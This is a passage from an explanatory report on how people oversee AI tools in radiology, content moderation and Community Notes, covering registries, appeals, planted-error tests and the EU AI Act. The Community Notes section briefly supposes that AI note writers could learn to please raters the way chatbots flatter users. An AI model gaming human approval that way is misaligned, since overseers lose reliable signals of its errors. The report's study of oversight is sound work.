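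The college also runs Assess-AI, a national registry that lets a hospital compare its tools' performance with results elsewhere. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were joining. The registry covers several uses of AI, including detecting bleeding inside the skull. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiologist's report, and the registry compares it with the AI's output. Staff can then investigate the disagreements.

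This method needs few enough resources to cover every scan, but it treats the radiologist's report as the right answer. If the radiologist accepts an error by the AI, the report matches the AI's output and the registry flags nothing. Greater trust in the AI could therefore hide a decline in its performance, as this invented example illustrates.

| | AI errors per 1,000 scans | Share that radiologists correct | Disagreements in the registry | Errors left in reports |
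|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Second year | 75 | 40% | 30 | 45 |

The registry shows the same number of disagreements in both years, although more than twice as many errors reach patients in the second. A hospital would need evidence that doesn't depend on the first radiologist's judgement to detect the change, such as later diagnoses or a fresh reading by someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer. The Swedish researchers had such evidence because they counted cancers that appeared after screening.

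Incident reports come directly from users, but few of them mention AI. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects reports of medical errors and near misses from across the state, found very few that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones says that reports involving AI more often describe it as helping to identify an event. The scarcity of reports blaming AI might mean that it rarely causes harm, but the authority warns that staff may not know that a device uses AI, or may not recognise that it contributed to a mistake.

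MedStar, an American health system, lets staff flag possible AI problems in its ordinary safety reports. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, MedStar's Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame a problem on something else. For example, if a sepsis model doesn't alert a nurse to a deteriorating patient, the nurse may report a delay in treatment and never think of the model.

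Combining reports from many hospitals could reveal patterns that no single hospital would see. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes how ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, expanded its reporting network in August 2026 to cover AI errors and near misses. Pooled reports would help with problems that users notice but can't explain, but would do little about errors that nobody recognises. ECRI also could not calculate an error rate from the reports without knowing how often hospitals use a tool.

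### Who should do which job?

The clinician treating the patient is usually the only person with the information, time and authority to overrule the AI before it does harm. She is far from a reliable safeguard, and the experiments suggest that clinical knowledge protects her from the AI's errors more than a short course on AI does. Hospitals therefore have reason to prefer an experienced clinician for difficult cases, as long as she still works without the AI often enough to be able to find what it misses.

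A team with access to the whole hospital's records and the power to restrict the AI tool should monitor its performance across many patients. The argument for this rests mainly on what information each group has, because no study appears to have asked users and a monitoring team to detect the same decline. The team should also include clinicians. In the Epic case, people who understood hospital work questioned a definition that the developer had accepted, and a nurse may know about a new routine that explains a sudden change in the data.

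There is no direct comparison for the first job either. The mammography and aneurysm experiments compared doctors with different amounts of medical experience, not regular users of a tool with equally skilled doctors who had never used it. The colonoscopy studies followed doctors as they began to use AI, but measured how well they found growths without it, not how often they caught its mistakes. Regular users might catch more mistakes because they know where the tool fails, or fewer because they have stopped checking for them, and the clinical evidence does not show which effect is stronger.

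Monitoring a medical AI would also be harder if clinicians no longer used it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting AI report apparently normal X-rays in the United Kingdom without a radiologist. Hospitals could then no longer audit the AI by comparing its reports with a radiologist's, and reports of harm would probably be too rare to replace this check. The article suggests that radiologists should still read a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal. Those radiologists would be outside overseers, and they would need to stay in practice at reading X-rays they no longer see every day.

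## Who should check automated content moderation?

Whether a post is abusive depends partly on who wrote it, who read it and what the words mean to them. A platform that removes a post for hate speech therefore has no later fact to check its decision against, unlike a hospital, which can compare an AI's answer with a later diagnosis.

"User" is also ambiguous here. A *moderator* works with a classifier, a program that scores posts for likely rule-breaking, and decides what happens to many of the posts it flags. A *member* is an account holder whose posts the classifier scores. Only the moderator is a user-overseer, because members rarely see how the classifier behaves and have no authority over it. But members may know things the moderator doesn't, such as what a word means in their own community. The volunteers who run communities on Reddit are both moderators and members.

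### The path of a post

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, describe how large platforms usually divide the work. The system immediately removes posts that it confidently flags. Trained moderators review less certain cases and posts that members report, and they hear appeals from the posts' authors. An author who loses can sometimes appeal to a body outside the company.

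| Step | Who acts | Errors they can catch | Errors they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | The classifier | None of its own | Confident mistakes |
| Report | Members who see the post | Abuse the classifier missed | Abuse that nobody there minds |
| Review | A moderator | Flagged posts that break no rule | Posts nobody flagged, unfamiliar slang |
| Appeal | The author, then a moderator | Wrongful removals | Removals nobody contests |
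| Outside appeal | An independent body | Mistakes the platform stands by | Almost everything, since few cases arrive |

Wrongful removals are easier to discover than missed abuse, because the person who posted usually knows about the removal and has reason to complain. According to *The Gray Area* (2026), Meta reports that AI tools found about 95% of the hate speech it removed from Facebook and Instagram before any user reported it. That figure leaves out the hate speech that stayed up and would include harmless posts that Meta removed by mistake.

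Platforms need human moderators as well as automated classifiers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) concludes that full automation would either remove a lot of harmless content or leave up a substantial share of hate speech. Even among the 0.5% of tweets that the classifier scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were offensive but did not target a protected group. In a simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hate speech in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. The number of people who can read a language therefore limits how much content in that language anyone can check.

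### What outsiders misread

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two community experts from Chicago neighbourhoods affected by gang violence with two social work students. All four labelled 1,851 tweets with images from young people connected to a gang member's network. The students had trained for the task and spent a week observing some of the accounts. The community experts had no training in what counted as aggression, because the researchers wanted the experts' own understanding of it.

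| Annotator | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Community expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |

The students recognised grief and drug use about as often as the experts did, but they saw far less aggression. The two groups disagreed about aggression in 19% of the tweets, and in about 95% of those cases only the experts saw it. When an image contained a hand gesture, disagreement rose to about 42%. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the same sign, which shows contempt. Nothing in the students' labels suggested that gestures mattered, so hiring more students would probably not have revealed the problem.

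These students would have removed too little, although people often worry that outsiders will remove too much. Some of the gap between the students and the experts may come from their response criterion, meaning how readily they labeled a tweet a threat. Patton and colleagues point out that a missed threat could lead to the death of someone the experts knew, while the students may have been wary of reinforcing a stereotype. Nobody recorded which tweets were real threats, so we can't calculate d′, which measures how well each group distinguished threats from other tweets. The experts disagreed with each other about aggression in 13.4% of the tweets. None of the four worked with a classifier, so the study compares domain knowledge and stake in the outcome, not familiarity with a system.

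In a larger study, outsiders more often erred in the other direction. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate 6,822 computer-generated posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders were more likely to call a post toxic when the group's members did not, especially if it was about women, Jewish people or LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. Showing the surrounding conversation reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, so giving moderators more context does not always reduce disagreement.

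Any two sets of three raters will sometimes disagree, so group membership does not explain all of the 27.5%. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, found small average differences between groups. Each of 25,500 news comments received five ratings from African American raters, five from LGBTQ raters and five from a control group from neither community. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were only 4% lower than the LGBTQ group's, and not significantly different from the African American group's. For threats, the control group's odds were 18% lower than the LGBTQ group's and 29% lower than the African American group's.

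These averages hide larger disagreements in both directions. Each community's raters differed from the control group by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. One comment sarcastically suggested that a man wasn't "brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. Every control rater called it toxic and no African American rater did. The ratings were reversed for a comment complaining that a news story had not mentioned that a killer was black and the victims were white. A platform that looked only at average scores could conclude that raters' identity hardly matters and misjudge comments like these.

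Raters' beliefs can matter more than their identity in how they judge posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. Raters who scored higher for racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, though Black raters found them slightly more offensive (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59). The two groups also did not differ significantly in how offensive they found harmless posts in African American English, a dialect that moderation tools often mistake for abuse. However, only 13% of the raters were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

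Later work found a more consistent effect of identity. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reanalyses several sets of toxicity ratings and links disagreement among raters to their ethnicity in all but one. A platform therefore has reason to recruit raters from the communities it moderates, but should not assume that one member of a community will judge a post as the whole community would.

### Insiders disagree too, and some have something to gain

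Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, show why a platform can't just ask "the community". *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing insiders with outsiders treats all insiders as if they had the same experience of hate. A gay colleague may tell a moderator that a post containing a slur is harmless, but another gay person may find the same post hurtful.

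Volunteer moderators of the same community also disagree, but usually only one of them decides a case because time is short. *Venire* (Koshy, 2024) presents a system that predicts which cases moderators would disagree on and sends those cases to a panel. The system made decisions more consistent and revealed disagreements that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but a panel can't correct a view that all its members share.

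Moderators who share their community's views are a problem when the community tolerates abuse. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which Reddit moderators tended to reinforce the dominant values of their communities, so marginalised members' posts were overlooked or removed. On a forum where everyone enjoys jokes about immigrants, the moderators may know enough to recognise the jokes as abuse but not object to them.

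Members can also abuse the reporting system. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that coordinated false reports against critics of the government. If a platform treats the number of reports as a sign of harm, a few hundred organised people can make a lawful post look worse than a threat that only its target has seen.

Partisanship can affect users' judgements. In 2022, Jennifer Allen and colleagues studied Birdwatch, Twitter's early system for letting members add notes to misleading tweets. Members were more likely to write negative notes about political opponents' tweets and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. The negative notes may still have been accurate, since opponents may have more reason to look for each other's mistakes. But a simple majority vote would have favoured whichever side had more raters.

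### Volunteers who write the filter's rules

Reddit's volunteer moderators can change how their filter works, a power few other moderators have. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues moderated on Reddit for over a year and interviewed 16 moderators about Automoderator, a program that acts on posts according to rules the moderators set. It saved the moderators time and spared them some disturbing material, but they still had to correct its mistakes, as MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports.

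Suppose a moderator sets the filter to remove every post containing a certain slur. Members who were discussing the slur or describing its use against them soon complain, and the moderator can correct the rule the same day. A hired reviewer at a large platform might notice the same mistake but would have to persuade another team to fix it.

The moderator learns mostly from complaints, though, and may never hear from members who give up and leave. The moderator is also judging their own rule. Jhaver and colleagues concluded that moderators need audit tools to help tune the filter. Such a tool might show a random sample of recent removals, including ones nobody contested.

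### Community Notes requires agreement between opponents

Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, is designed to use members' knowledge without letting one side decide which notes appear. Members of X (formerly Twitter) propose notes that correct or explain a post, and other members rate them. X leaves the post up, and shows a note with it only if enough raters who usually disagree find the note helpful.

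The basic version of the algorithm predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating and i_u measures how generous the rater is. The algorithm uses past ratings to place each rater (f_u) and each note (f_n) on a scale of viewpoints. When a rater and a note are on the same side, f_u × f_n is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the basic version, X shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40.

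In this invented example, 80% of raters are at +1 on the scale and 20% are at −1, and μ + i_u is 0.20 for every rater. The example leaves out a correction that pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings.

| Note | Rating from +1 side | Rating from −1 side | Average rating | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes |
| B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.35 | No |

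Note B has the higher average because the larger side rates it highly, but the raters' viewpoint explains much of that support. A partisan group would therefore gain little by recruiting more raters who all vote the same way. It could still try to have its raters vote moderately on other notes, so that the algorithm wrongly classifies them as people with different views.

Because notes require agreement, a correct one may never appear if one side rejects a well-documented fact. Two political opponents may also agree on a note because neither understands the slang in the post. Low coverage is another weakness. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Meta's version on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website debunked. Members may have annotated false posts that the website never checked, so the share of all false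 posts with a note may differ.

### Members now check notes that AI writes

AI programs now propose many of the Community Notes on X, so the people who rate the notes are overseeing AI. Indicator reports that eight bots write half of all notes, in an article linked from its *AI Community Notes tracker*. According to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), X itself runs the six bots that dominate the system. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. Raters must approve a note before X shows it widely, so the crowd oversees the AI in real time.

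Raters seem to like the AI's notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Because notes that appear at different times attract different raters, the researchers also did a comparison using only people who had rated every note on a post. Those people rated the AI's notes significantly more helpful than the human ones.

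However, raters on both sides might find a fluent note helpful even if it contains a false detail. The 2025 proposal would use members' ratings to improve the AI writers, which could then learn to please raters as chatbots learn to flatter users. The bridging rule would reduce the reward for pleasing only one political side, but it can't penalise an error that neither side notices.

Raters' time is limited too, so the system described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) limits how many notes an AI writer may submit based on how often its earlier notes succeeded. This saves raters from reading many poor notes, but a writer with a good record may also attract less scrutiny. Raters can reject a note, and the paper describes people as the "ultimate authority" over which notes appear, but their authority is limited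 because X controls the algorithm and runs the busiest writers.

### Do people notice when the AI misjudges a post?

Experienced moderators can resist a classifier's mistakes, at least when those mistakes are common. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat each judge 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with the supposedly offending words highlighted as well. The researchers planted two kinds of error. One post in ten broke no rule but came with an explanation of why it did, and another tenth broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation.

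Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the posts with planted errors. Highlighting made them 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post. The moderators knew their policy well, and when the screen showed only the rule, 80% said they looked at it only when in doubt and 12% ignored it. But one explanation in five was wrong, which often reminded them to check. Moderators might be less careful with a classifier that was wrong once in 200 posts.

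People without that experience are easier to mislead. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) found that an early language model's explanations led evaluators to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts, as a platform's members would, and choose the law each one broke. Two-thirds of them had help from an AI, which was wrong about one of the two illegal posts each person saw.

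| Help from the AI | Chose the right law when the AI was right | Chose the right law when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggested law, with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI gave a single wrong suggestion, up to 54% of people followed it, although some of them may have chosen a different wrong law. Balanced arguments helped most when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as naming a closely related law. They raised d′ from 1.0 to 1.6, counting a right choice despite the AI's mistake as a hit and a wrong choice when the AI was right as a false alarm. The arguments therefore seem to have improved people's judgement, not just made them more suspicious. But the median decision time when the AI was right also rose from 204 to 236 seconds, too slow for a professional who spends 18 seconds on a post.

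Human checking can hide a classifier's errors from the platform. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions made workers more confident and moved their labels closer to the AI's, but did not make them faster. The AI scored much better when graded against these workers' labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. A platform that measures its classifier against the decisions of moderators who saw its answers has the same problem as the radiology registry that treats a radiologist's report as the truth.

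### Appeal bodies and auditors

Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds through a trust, can order the company to restore or remove a post. In 2023 the Board received almost 400,000 appeals, decided just over 50 cases and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. Some were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses itself after the Board asks about a post. These always count as overturned, which raises the percentage.

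Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users whose post a platform removed, or whose report it rejected, can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to a certified independent body. The platform doesn't have to follow the body's decision. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about posts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Not every reversal means that someone examined the post and found a mistake, because one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, rules against a platform by default if the platform doesn't supply the disputed post.

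The Act also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the platform meets its legal duties, so they can ask about posts that nobody appealed. The Act bans fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten years in a row with the same platform, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

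Being independent doesn't help these reviewers understand the community. A reviewer in Dublin with no connection to Meta may misread a hand gesture from Chicago as easily as Meta's own moderators might. The person who posted the gesture can explain it when appealing a removal, but has no reason to explain it if it was a threat and the platform left it up.

### Why appealed cases are not a fair sample

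A reversal rate of 52% does not show that platforms get half their decisions wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they will win, and the Oversight Board chooses cases that raise difficult or important questions. In this invented example, two platforms each remove 10,000 posts, and the appeal body never makes a mistake.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
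| Share of wrongful removals appealed | 20% | 5% |
| Share of correct removals appealed | 2% | 5% |
| Total appeals | 290 | 500 |
| Appeals that succeed | 100 (34%) | 50 (10%) |

Platform B makes twice as many mistakes, but its reversal rate is less than a third of Platform A's. Platform B's members might not know how to appeal, or might not expect anyone to listen. A platform could also lower its reversal rate by making appeals so tiresome that people with good cases gave up. Appeals are also a poor measure of missed abuse when the target never saw the post or was afraid to report it.

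To estimate its real error rates, a platform would have to have people judge a random sample of all its decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, without seeing the classifier's output. People who know the community could explain what each post meant, and outside reviewers could then decide whether that meaning broke the rules. The sample would have to be large because abuse is rare. If one in 1,000 of the posts left up is abusive, a random sample of 1,000 of those posts will contain about one abusive post. The platform could find more abuse by sampling borderline posts more heavily, then correct its estimate for the oversampling. It would still need to include some posts that the classifier rated as clearly harmless, because these would include abusive posts that use a slur or gesture the classifier doesn't recognize.

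## How can users and outsiders share the work?

A second overseer helps only by catching faults that the first one misses. If both tend to overlook the same faults, the second adds little, however skilled.

Suppose that one overseer misses a share *m₁* of all faults and another misses a share *m₂*. The probability that both miss a given fault is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the answer when the two overseers' misses are unrelated, and the second adjusts for overlap. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if knowing that one overseer missed a fault doesn't help predict whether the other did, and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults. All the figures in this table are invented.

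| Pair | Miss rates | ρ | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users with similar habits | 40% and 40% | 0.8 | 35% |
| Two users with unrelated misses | 40% and 40% | 0 | 16% |
| User and outsider with unrelated misses | 40% and 50% | 0 | 20% |
| User and outsider with similar misses | 40% and 50% | 0.6 | 35% |

In the first row, the second user reduces undetected faults only from 40% to 35%. The outsider in the third row reduces them to 20%, even though the outsider is a worse overseer than the second user. Even an outsider who missed 88% of faults would help as much as that second user, provided the outsider's misses were unrelated to the first user's. But outsiders do not always have a low ρ. The two social work students who labelled tweets from Chicago were both outsiders, and both saw far less aggression than the community experts did.

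Researchers have rarely measured ρ for people who oversee AI. They could do so by giving a user and an outsider the same 100 faulty outputs, mixed in with sound ones. If the user missed 40, the outsider missed 50 and both missed 30, ρ would be (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.245, or about 0.4. Without such a test, an organisation can only guess ρ from what the two share, such as training or a deadline.

The formula assumes that one objection is enough to stop an output, but this rule also produces more false alarms. Two overseers who each object to 10% of sound outputs would together stop 19% of them if their objections were unrelated. Requiring both to object would cut that to 1%, but the user and outsider in the third row would then catch only 30% of faults.

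### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If two overseers read the AI's answer before they judge a case, a mistake in it can mislead them both, which raises ρ. To prevent this, each can record a judgement before seeing the answer, then look at the case again if the answer differs from that judgement.

Some evidence suggests that hiding the AI's answer protects people from its errors. When Chen and colleagues asked tutors and crowd workers to judge remarks to students, those who saw no AI label made fewer errors on remarks the AI mislabeled. But hiding the answer also removes its help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that included 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though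 the smaller gain could be due to chance. Other participants answered parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They showed no sign of over-relying on it, but when the model was right, they scored 25.1 points lower than those who saw its answers.

Reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also gained more from the AI's correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. They caught most, but not all, of its mistakes and generally did better than either unaided reviewers or the AI alone.

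Asking users for a first judgement before showing them the AI's answer might keep most of both benefits. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors even when they saw its answer after giving their own. Recording first judgements would also improve monitoring. A registry that compares a radiology tool's answers with radiologists' final reports can't detect the tool's errors that radiologists accept, but judgements they made before seeing the tool's answers could reveal some of those errors.

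The main drawback is the time it takes, because the overseer has to do the whole task. Someone overseeing a coding agent would have to write the program themselves. Before reading the agent's code, a developer could instead write down what it must do and which tests it must pass. A hospital could ask radiologists to judge a random tenth of scans before seeing the AI's answer, which would be enough to show how often the AI changes their minds for the worse.

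### Separate second readings

In a separate second reading, another person judges the same case without knowing the first verdict, because a reader who knew it might follow it. Laux warns that groups can amplify their members' errors instead of correcting them.

A colleague who uses the same tool but had no part in the decision knows how the tool fails, but may have picked up the same habits as the first reader. An equally qualified outsider who has never used the tool probably has a lower ρ, but may also miss more. The table shows that either could be the better choice, so an organisation would need to test both.

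Two readers also need a way to settle disagreements. Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to improve a decision by combining their judgements, and suggests adding a third. A third reader who sees only the disputed cases can break ties but can't find a fault that the first two both missed.

Reading everything twice roughly doubles the work. In the Swedish mammography trial, screening with AI found more cancers even though only some mammograms had two readers, so a second human reader may not be worthwhile for every case. But the AI also helped the radiologists find cancers, so the trial can't show how much the second reader contributed.

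### Planted errors

Airport baggage screeners, like overseers of reliable AI, rarely see what they are looking for, so software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn whether they caught the test image, and managers can track how often they do. An organisation could test its AI overseers the same way, by mixing outputs with known errors into their ordinary work. Anthropic did something similar when it changed a permission prompt to show a dangerous command that would not run.

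Planting errors lets an organisation measure how many faults its overseers miss, and gives overseers the feedback that ordinary use often lacks. It also makes faults more common. If five in every 1,000 outputs are faulty and the organisation adds 20 planted ones, the faulty share rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Without the planted errors, and with misses and false alarms equally bad, overseers do best to object only when what they see is at least 199 times as likely in a faulty output as in a sound one. The planted errors lower that threshold to about 40. Overseers then have more reason to object, but they will also object to more sound outputs, so the organisation should track their false alarms too.

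A useful measurement of how often an overseer catches errors requires many planted errors. If an overseer catches 20 out of 25, their true hit rate could plausibly be from 61% to 91%. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows that range to 71–87%.

Users and outsiders can share the work of testing whether users notice planted errors. Users can supply failures they have come across, which makes the tests realistic. An outsider should choose and hide the errors, because users would recognise any they had planted themselves. The outsider can also add kinds of failure that no user has reported. Even then, the tests will leave out failures that nobody has thought of.

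Somebody must also remove each planted error before it does harm. A false bleed in a real patient's record could lead to unnecessary treatment, so a hospital might do better to test radiologists on old scans in a separate session. But the radiologists would then know they were being tested and might look more carefully than usual.

### Outside review of approved cases

Once a user approves an output, people might not look at it again unless something goes wrong. An outsider can review a random sample of approved outputs to estimate how many faults users missed. Engineering colleges rechecked auditors' readings in Gujarat in a similar way.

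If a reviewer finds no faults in *n* randomly chosen cases, they can be 95% confident that the share of faulty cases is below 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 therefore suggests that fewer than 1% of approved cases are faulty. This assumes that the reviewer catches every fault in the sample. A reviewer who catches half of the faults can conclude only that fewer than 2% of cases are faulty. One who overlooks the same faults as the user may find nothing wrong, however large the sample is.

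Reviewing only approved cases doesn't reveal false alarms, so the sample should include some outputs that the user rejected. The review also comes too late to prevent harm in the sampled cases. It is a form of systemic oversight, and its value depends on whether somebody changes or restricts the system when the results are bad.

### Letting users report patterns

Users may notice a pattern long before it appears in a sample, but they often can't change or withdraw the system, so they need a way to report the pattern to someone who can.

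The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, cases where a person rejects the AI's decision, and to use patterns of disagreement to guide monitoring, training and updates to the model. This is professional advice, not evidence that the method works. One advantage over incident reports is that a nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert leaves a record even if she never thinks of blaming the AI.

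Suppose nurses on one ward start dismissing 40% of alerts instead of 20%. An outsider with the hospital's records can see the increase, but perhaps only the nurses know whether the alerts have got worse, a new routine has made them redundant, or the ward is short of staff. The records will not include wrong advice that the nurses accepted, so the hospital would still need to review a sample of cases.

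### Laux's six principles

Laux proposes a more general way to design oversight. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because their institutions assume that officials may fail or abuse their power. Laux condenses Sztompka's principles into six for AI, intended mainly for public institutions. In the fourth, "competence" means an institution's powers, not its skill.

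| Principle | What it involves | Does it need outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Giving reasons and evidence that overseers can do the job | No, though they could run the tests |
| Periodical mandates | Rotating auditors | Yes |
| Collective decisions | Having several people decide | No, colleagues could do it |
| Limited competence of institutions | Dividing power among bodies that check one another | Yes |
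| Justiciability and accountability | Letting affected people complain, appeal or sue | Yes, to hear the case |
| Transparency | Publishing how oversight works and how well it performs | No, but it helps outsiders check |

The last column is an interpretation, because Laux distinguishes overseers by whether they could influence the original decision, not by whether they use the system. He applies periodical mandates and limited competence only to those who review decisions afterwards.

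The principles can conflict. Rotation may protect auditors from capture but remove them just as they become skilled, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. He derived the principles from democratic theory and did not test them. They are most useful as a list of ways an arrangement could fail. For example, a hospital with excellent second readers may still give patients no way to challenge the readers' decisions.

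### Keeping the work bearable

All these arrangements depend on people who keep doing the work carefully. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most marked every answer themselves and compared their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. They were unsure of their responsibilities, and one said the layout of the answers had drawn them back into old grading habits.

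Participants then designed interfaces to make the overseer's role clearer. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that overseers would not feel obliged to judge every one. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. One participant had concentrated on tests with full marks, where any correction takes points away from a student, and felt bad about it. So which tests overseers review can affect how hard it feels to object.

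A longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors at work for three months on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. The tutors read anonymised conversations and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour in at least five a week. They didn't rely on the assistant for their own work and took no part in the conversations, so they were outside overseers with domain knowledge.

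The tutors had a manageable workload and plenty of freedom, but they found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They were also unsure how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat but not in another.

In week nine, Faas and colleagues added several features to the tutors' software and used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before. But the researchers updated the assistant only once, and the tutors still doubted that their work mattered.

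Faas and colleagues argue that someone, such as the teaching team, has to decide how the assistant should behave. Better software could not settle what counted as a fault, and until someone decides that, nobody can count the tutors' correct detections and false alarms. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it can't show that more satisfying work led to better oversight. The tutors also had the new features for only about three weeks.

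The filter also shows that overseers' needs can conflict with good measurement. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so the tutors had to skip most of them. Choosing the interesting ones made the work less dull, but a sample chosen that way can't be used to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. An organisation could assign each overseer some cases at random and let them choose the rest.

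### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems do not settle whether overseers should be users. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong AI advice still lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI.

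The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but can otherwise organise the work as they choose. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk, as the Act defines risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A deployer can hardly do this well unless its users have a way to report what they see.

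The Act requires a second overseer only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either can block a false match, as the formula for joint misses assumes. But both may be daily users from the same office, in which case ρ could be high. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

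None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, set new starting dates:

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
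| Supporting the AI literacy of staff | Already |

The new duties generally do not apply to systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may also limit Article 14 for some products if other EU law protects people equally well. The literacy duty is weaker than before because organisations now only have to support their staff's learning, not ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

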